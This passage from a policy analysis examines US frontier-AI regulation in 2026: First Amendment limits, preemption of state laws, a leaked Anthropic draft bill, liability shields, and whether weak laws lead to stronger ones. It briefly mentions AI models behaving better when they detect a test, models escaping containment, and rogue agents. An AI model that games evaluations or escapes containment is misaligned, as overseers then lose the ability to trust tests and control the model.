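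CAP would let Congress override a restriction. But since a Supreme Court decision in 1983, Congress can cancel an executive action only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Congress would then need two-thirds of both houses to overrule the president who issued the restriction. If restrictions instead expired after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend them, the president would need Congress's support to keep one in place.

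Americans for Responsible Innovation supports a government power to block models in extraordinary cases, but its president said in *Trump Admin Blocks Anthropic’s Latest AI Model* that the action against Anthropic did not meet the standard of a "clear, rules-based process". Anthropic took much the same position on the day its models were blocked.

### The First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, so companies could use it to challenge limits on releasing models and requirements to publish information about them.

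The leading case on software began when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, learned that he needed a government licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. They reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The court later withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case, which means the ruling does not bind other courts. The government also relaxed its rules.

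Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude from this history that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train models but not the weights, which instruct a computer and mean nothing to a reader. They think it also protects what people write with a model's help. Even if releasing a model counts as speech, they expect courts to allow an approval system with proper procedures, provided Congress clearly authorises it.

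They favour such restrictions. The law is less settled than their conclusion suggests. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that a drug-style approval system is incompatible with a technology so closely tied to speech.

*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, shows what proper procedures might mean. The Supreme Court said that a state could require a licence to show a film only if the censor decided quickly, went to court promptly to defend a ban and had to prove that the film was unprotected by the First Amendment. The order of 12 June met none of these conditions, which closely resemble the safeguards that Anthropic proposes.

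Making AI research secret would be harder to defend. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher say the government could suppress research only if it showed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

Disclosure duties raise a different problem because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the duty was reasonable and not too burdensome. A report that someone has stolen a model's weights should easily meet that standard.

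Courts might block a law that requires companies to report their assessments of their own risks. In 2024 the appeals court that covers California blocked a state law requiring online businesses to report on how their services might harm children, because the law made them give opinions about harmful content. Weeks later the same court blocked a law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation.

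SB 53 also requires companies to make judgements about harm. The state could reply that a model's ability to help someone culture a virus is a product safety issue, whereas the earlier laws concerned lawful speech that some people disliked. That seems the better argument, but it is untested.

The table gives a rough ranking of the duties by how likely a First Amendment challenge would be to succeed.

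| Duty | Risk of losing in court | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report a theft of weights or a serious accident | Low | The company reports facts |
| Publish the results of safety tests | Fairly low | Mostly facts, though the choice of tests can be controversial |
| Publish an assessment of the company's own risks | Moderate | The company has to give opinions |
| Wait for approval before releasing a model | Moderate with quick decisions and appeals, higher without them | It may be a prior restraint |
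| Keep research secret | High | It stops people from publishing ideas |
| Change a model's answers about politics | Very high | The government is choosing between opinions |

Officials can't safely avoid these limits by making informal threats. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a regulator may not threaten companies with enforcement to make them suppress or punish speech it dislikes. But someone has to sue to enforce that rule, and a developer waiting for permission to release a model worth billions of dollars has a strong reason not to.

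Legislators could make a disclosure law safer by requiring only facts, such as which tests a company ran and the scores. But the law would then leave out the developer's judgement of how much danger remains, which is often what outsiders most need to compare with the evidence.

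## When a weak law could be worse than none

A law that required companies to report only facts would be weaker than one that also required their judgement of the danger, but it could still be worth having. Some weak laws, though, leave people with less protection than they would have had without them, as the federal CAN-SPAM Act did in California. In September 2003 the state banned commercial email to people who had not agreed to receive it, and let recipients sue for $1,000 a message. The federal act overrode most of that law on 1 January 2004, the day the ban was supposed to start. Under the federal act, a company could email people until they told it to stop, and recipients could not sue.

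A federal AI law could do the same. It could also protect developers from lawsuits, lock in bad rules, give people false confidence or make a better law less likely. Any of these effects could make a particular bill worse than no law, contrary to the strong claim that every statutory framework is better than none.

### Overriding the states

A federal bill's wording determines how much state law it displaces. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, produced three versions of their bill in 2026, and Anthropic wrote a rival text.

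| Text | State laws it would override | State laws it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | Laws on how people use AI |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models | Most others |
| Anthropic's draft (leaked in October) | Much the same as the July bill, plus state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Laws on child safety, civil rights, whistleblowers and liability |
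| Revised FRONTIER Act (by December) | No stronger state laws | Stronger state laws |

The June draft went furthest. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office expected it to override a California law on disclosing training data and to "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general would have enforced the federal standards instead. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would prevent states from ever requiring more than the minimum they require now.

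More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the draft, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The sponsors then narrowed the list of state laws the bill would override. Bullock, who had objected mainly to the June draft's preemption of state laws, called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though other parts of it had changed too.

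King makes a reasonable case for a single national rule. Fifty states could require fifty versions of the same report, or impose requirements that contradict each other. For example, one state might tell developers to keep users' conversations for a year so that investigators could study misuse, while another told them to delete the conversations within a month. A company might then have to build a separate product for each state or leave one of them.

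Preemption may also be necessary to pass any federal safety law. LawAI reports that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that overrode state AI laws before Trahan agreed. If Republicans won't vote for a safety law without preemption, the realistic choice is between a federal law that overrides state laws and no federal law.

But a national rule doesn't have to prevent stricter state ones. Congress could write the rule so that it overrides a state law only where a company can't obey both. It could also compromise, as it did for cars. Since 1967 federal law has stopped states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but California can ask for permission to set stricter ones. Since 1977 other states have been able to copy California's standards but not write their own, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules. The compromise isn't secure, though,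 since Congress revoked three of California's permissions in 2025.

Salib pointed out in 2025 that Congress could override state safety laws later if they turned out to be badly written or incompatible. Recovering the laws that states would have passed if not for a ban would be much harder.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The company had spent the summer calling for binding regulation, so its allies expected a strong bill, and many of them were appalled by the draft.

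Under the draft bill that Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, independent evaluators would check developers' models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The developer could pay its evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to register with the department, but Hashim notes that they could certify their own competence.

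Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The auditors in Gujarat had the same incentive and often reported false readings. Under the July FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Commerce Department would license the evaluators of the largest developers and could revoke a licence for shoddy work.

To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control would cause a catastrophe on the scale set by California's law. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that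 the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

The July FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model in an emergency before a judge rules. This matters most for an open-weight model, because a judge's order is nearly useless once thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

Hashim thought the draft arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it would be with no new law. But Hashim also thought the draft had good rules on company security, and that it handled automated AI research and models that escape containment better than the FRONTIER Act did.

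Anthropic's explanations changed over time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) quotes a company statement that the bill "represents the proposals" in Anthropic's June framework. Within days Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the bill's preemption wording needed to match the framework better. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that Amodei said in December he had not read the text, his team had gone further than it was supposed to, and the preemption language was too broad. He said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

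*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a critical commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), includes Cimino's longer defence. Cimino said the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, and that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds it had taken from California. He said Anthropic would make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said courts should apply a meaningful standard to guard against abuse of the power to block models, but not one so demanding that officials could never use it.

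He compared the court procedure to workplace-safety law, under which federal officials have to ask a judge to stop work that is about to kill someone. That is a real precedent, but in coal mines an inspector who finds an imminent danger can order the miners out at once, and the owner can challenge the order afterwards. Mowshowitz wants a rule like that for AI, because some AI disasters might be irreversible. He also notes that the government's only source of information from inside the company would probably be an evaluator the developer had chosen.

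Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved after what happened to Fable 5, but the draft might not have protected the company. Stanciuc reports that the draft barred any other agency or official from suspending a model, while Cimino said that the draft did not replace export controls. If Cimino is right, officials could have avoided the judge by sending another letter like the one in June.

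As leaked, the draft would probably have done some good at first. It would have required outside evaluation nationwide, whereas Illinois's audits won't start until 2028, and California's current safety law gives the state no power to block a model anyway. Later, the draft would have done harm by preventing California from giving itself the shutdown power that Newsom's administration proposed in November. It might also have stopped state judges from issuing some orders they can issue now. Someone who expects the states to keep strengthening their laws and Congress to do little should consider the leaked draft worse than no federal law.

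### Protection from lawsuits

Cimino's other precedent for preemption was the federal law on high-risk medical devices, which shows how safety rules can weaken liability. In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during an operation. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that the Riegels could not sue the manufacturer under New York law over the device's design, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it and Congress had barred states from adding their own requirements.

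In return for losing the right to sue, patients at least got an FDA review, which took an average of about 1,200 hours for each device of this kind. A developer that got the same protection for publishing a plan it wrote itself would be giving the public very little. If, for example, fear of lawsuits removes 4% of the risk, and a new law removes 3% but ends the lawsuits, the law makes people less safe.

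Congress can easily avoid this danger by stating that a safety law doesn't affect ordinary lawsuits. Cimino says Anthropic's draft preserved state liability law, so this objection doesn't apply to it. Developers would still benefit indirectly, because they could argue that obeying the safety law shows they were careful. American courts usually treat such compliance as evidence rather than a complete defence.

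### Rules that officials can't change

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to ban dangerous chemicals, but only if a ban was the least burdensome way to deal with the risk. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. The EPA did not ban another existing chemical under that power until after Congress rewrote the law in 2016.

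Anthropic's draft carried a similar risk, because officials may not bring cases they expect to lose. It also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models. With the state laws gone, only Congress could have tightened the rules. Hashim thought this indefensible for a company whose co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027.

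The July FRONTIER Act had a smaller fault of this kind. It let officials raise its threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, so they could not have responded if better algorithms brought some of the most capable models below the threshold. King wants officials to be able to move the threshold in either direction, and to cover any model that does well enough on tests of dangerous abilities.

These are mostly arguments for better drafting. California's law contains almost no technical standards, so it can hardly freeze them. King praises the FRONTIER Act for leaving technical judgements to licensed evaluators, who can change their methods without waiting for Congress.

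### False security

In his 2024 veto message, Newsom argued that SB 1047 "could give the public a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

That argument applies only to laws that rely on size, and it isn't decisive even against those. A law on large models doesn't make small ones more dangerous, unless people wrongly believe it covers them and take fewer precautions. Newsom himself didn't treat the problem as a reason to reject every such law. A year later he signed one with a revenue test that leaves out even more developers, though the annual review of its definitions partly answers his complaint.

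A broader version of the argument could apply to any safety law. In 1967 the US Federal Trade Commission began using a machine to measure the tar in cigarettes. Many smokers switched to brands with low readings instead of quitting. But they took deeper puffs than the machine did and covered the tiny air holes in the filters with their fingers, so they inhaled far more tar than the machine measured. The commission withdrew its support for the method in 2008.

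Official tests of AI models could mislead people in the same way, especially if models behave better when they detect a test. A hospital might read that a model had passed and put off improving its own security. If the law removed 5% of the risk, but misplaced confidence led people to drop precautions that had removed 6%, the law would do more harm than good.

There is little sign so far that California's law has falsely reassured people or weakened demand for stricter rules. Since it took effect, Illinois has added an audit requirement, California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, and members of Congress have proposed much stricter rules. This is weak evidence, because the rogue agents of summer 2026 would have alarmed people anyway. Still, disclosure laws are less likely to reassure people falsely than laws under which the government declares a model safe, because some of what companies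 have to disclose is bad news.

### The objection from people who want a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, thinks that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said that it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that nothing less would be enough. In March 2023 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training because he thought the letter asked for too little.

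MIRI researchers published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The threshold in California's SB 53 is a hundred times higher, so the treaty would ban training any model that the law covers.

If MIRI is right, a law that tells developers to manage the risk of losing control of their models requires something that nobody knows how to do. Companies could comply on paper, continue developing the models, and tell the public that they were managing the danger as the law required. The law would then give them legitimacy without making anyone safer. *The Compendium*, a 2024 essay by Connor Leahy and four co-authors, similarly argued that AI companies were using voluntary plans to keep real regulation away.

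In 2007 the head of the FDA, Andrew von Eschenbach, raised the same worry about cigarettes. He told Congress that if his agency regulated them, people might conclude that they were safe and smoke more. Congress gave the agency that power in 2009 but banned companies from suggesting that the FDA had approved or endorsed their products. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 21% that year to about 12% in 2022. Taxes and other measures contributed to the fall, but the increase he feared did not happen. An AI law could similarly forbid developers from presenting a filed safety plan as government approval.

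Modest laws also create some of what a halt would require. MIRI's proposed treaty would depend on officials who could find large clusters of chips, measure training runs and inspect companies. Those officials would gain practice from developers' reports and learn from them which companies to inspect. Someone who wants a halt can therefore support a disclosure law as a step towards it, unless they think the law would make a halt less likely.

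### Whether weak laws lead to stronger ones

Hashim feared that Anthropic's bill would make a stronger law less likely. Politicians were unusually willing to regulate AI in October 2026, and a weak bill might have satisfied them.

The invented values used earlier show when this should worry people. Suppose the safety-plan law's net benefit of 4 and the expert agency's net benefit of 8 are yearly figures, and the agency could not start work for two years. Over ten years, passing the safety-plan law and keeping it yields 40. Holding out for the agency yields 64 if Congress creates it and nothing if Congress doesn't. So even if passing the safety-plan law would rule out the agency completely, holding out makes sense only if the chance of Congress creating the agency is above 62.5%.

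The answer is different for someone who thinks a halt would be worth 100 a year. If a halt has a 20% chance of starting after two years, holding out is worth 160 on average. Passing the safety-plan law first is worth about 155 if the law reduces that chance to 15%, and about 163 if the chance falls only to 16%. So people who want a halt can reasonably oppose a law that others would welcome, because of a small effect on later politics that nobody can measure.

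Predictions about such effects are unreliable. In September 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that, according to sources, a bill from senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. By early December, it was not among the three main proposals before Congress.

American history offers examples of both outcomes:

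| First federal law | Its main weakness | What came later | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, 1906 | Companies did not have to show that medicines were safe | A duty to show safety, 1938 | 32 years |
| Coal mines, 1910 | Federal staff had no right to inspect mines | A right to inspect, 1941 | 31 years |
| Cigarettes, 1965 | A mild warning on packets and none in advertisements | A ban on television and radio advertising, 1970 | 5 years |
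| Chemicals, 1976 | A heavy burden of proof for bans | A rewritten law, 2016 | 40 years |
| Spam, 2003 | Companies can send email until people object | No major strengthening by 2026 | Over 22 years |

Congress eventually strengthened four of the five laws, but these are well-known cases rather than a fair sample, so they can't show how often weak laws are strengthened. The long waits are discouraging for anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years. Disasters also prompted much of the strengthening. The drug law of 1938 followed a mass poisoning, and Congress gave coal inspectors strong powers only in 1969, after an explosion in West Virginia killed 78 miners.

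Even so, the agencies that weak laws created sometimes helped bring about stronger laws. In 1933 the FDA put together an exhibition of dangerous products that it had no power to ban, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman, and used it to argue for a new law. When the poisonous medicine appeared in 1937, officials could seize it only on a technicality: the manufacturer had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it didn't. Officials recovered most of it. Congress already had a stronger bill to work on.

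AI laws have been strengthened faster. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes how the June federal draft adopted and greatly expanded the audits in Illinois's bill, which had already gone further than California's law. California began planning to strengthen its law just over a year after Newsom signed it. But a weak law can also weaken a stronger one, as California's did with New York's RAISE Act.

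The cigarette law is the most useful precedent for legislators who have to accept preemption to get a bill passed. It stopped regulators from requiring health warnings in advertisements, but only until July 1969. As that date approached, regulators proposed strong new rules, and Congress had to return to the subject. It banned broadcast advertising but also permanently barred states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds. A time limit like the one in the June 2026 draft gives both the industry and supporters of stronger rules a second chance.
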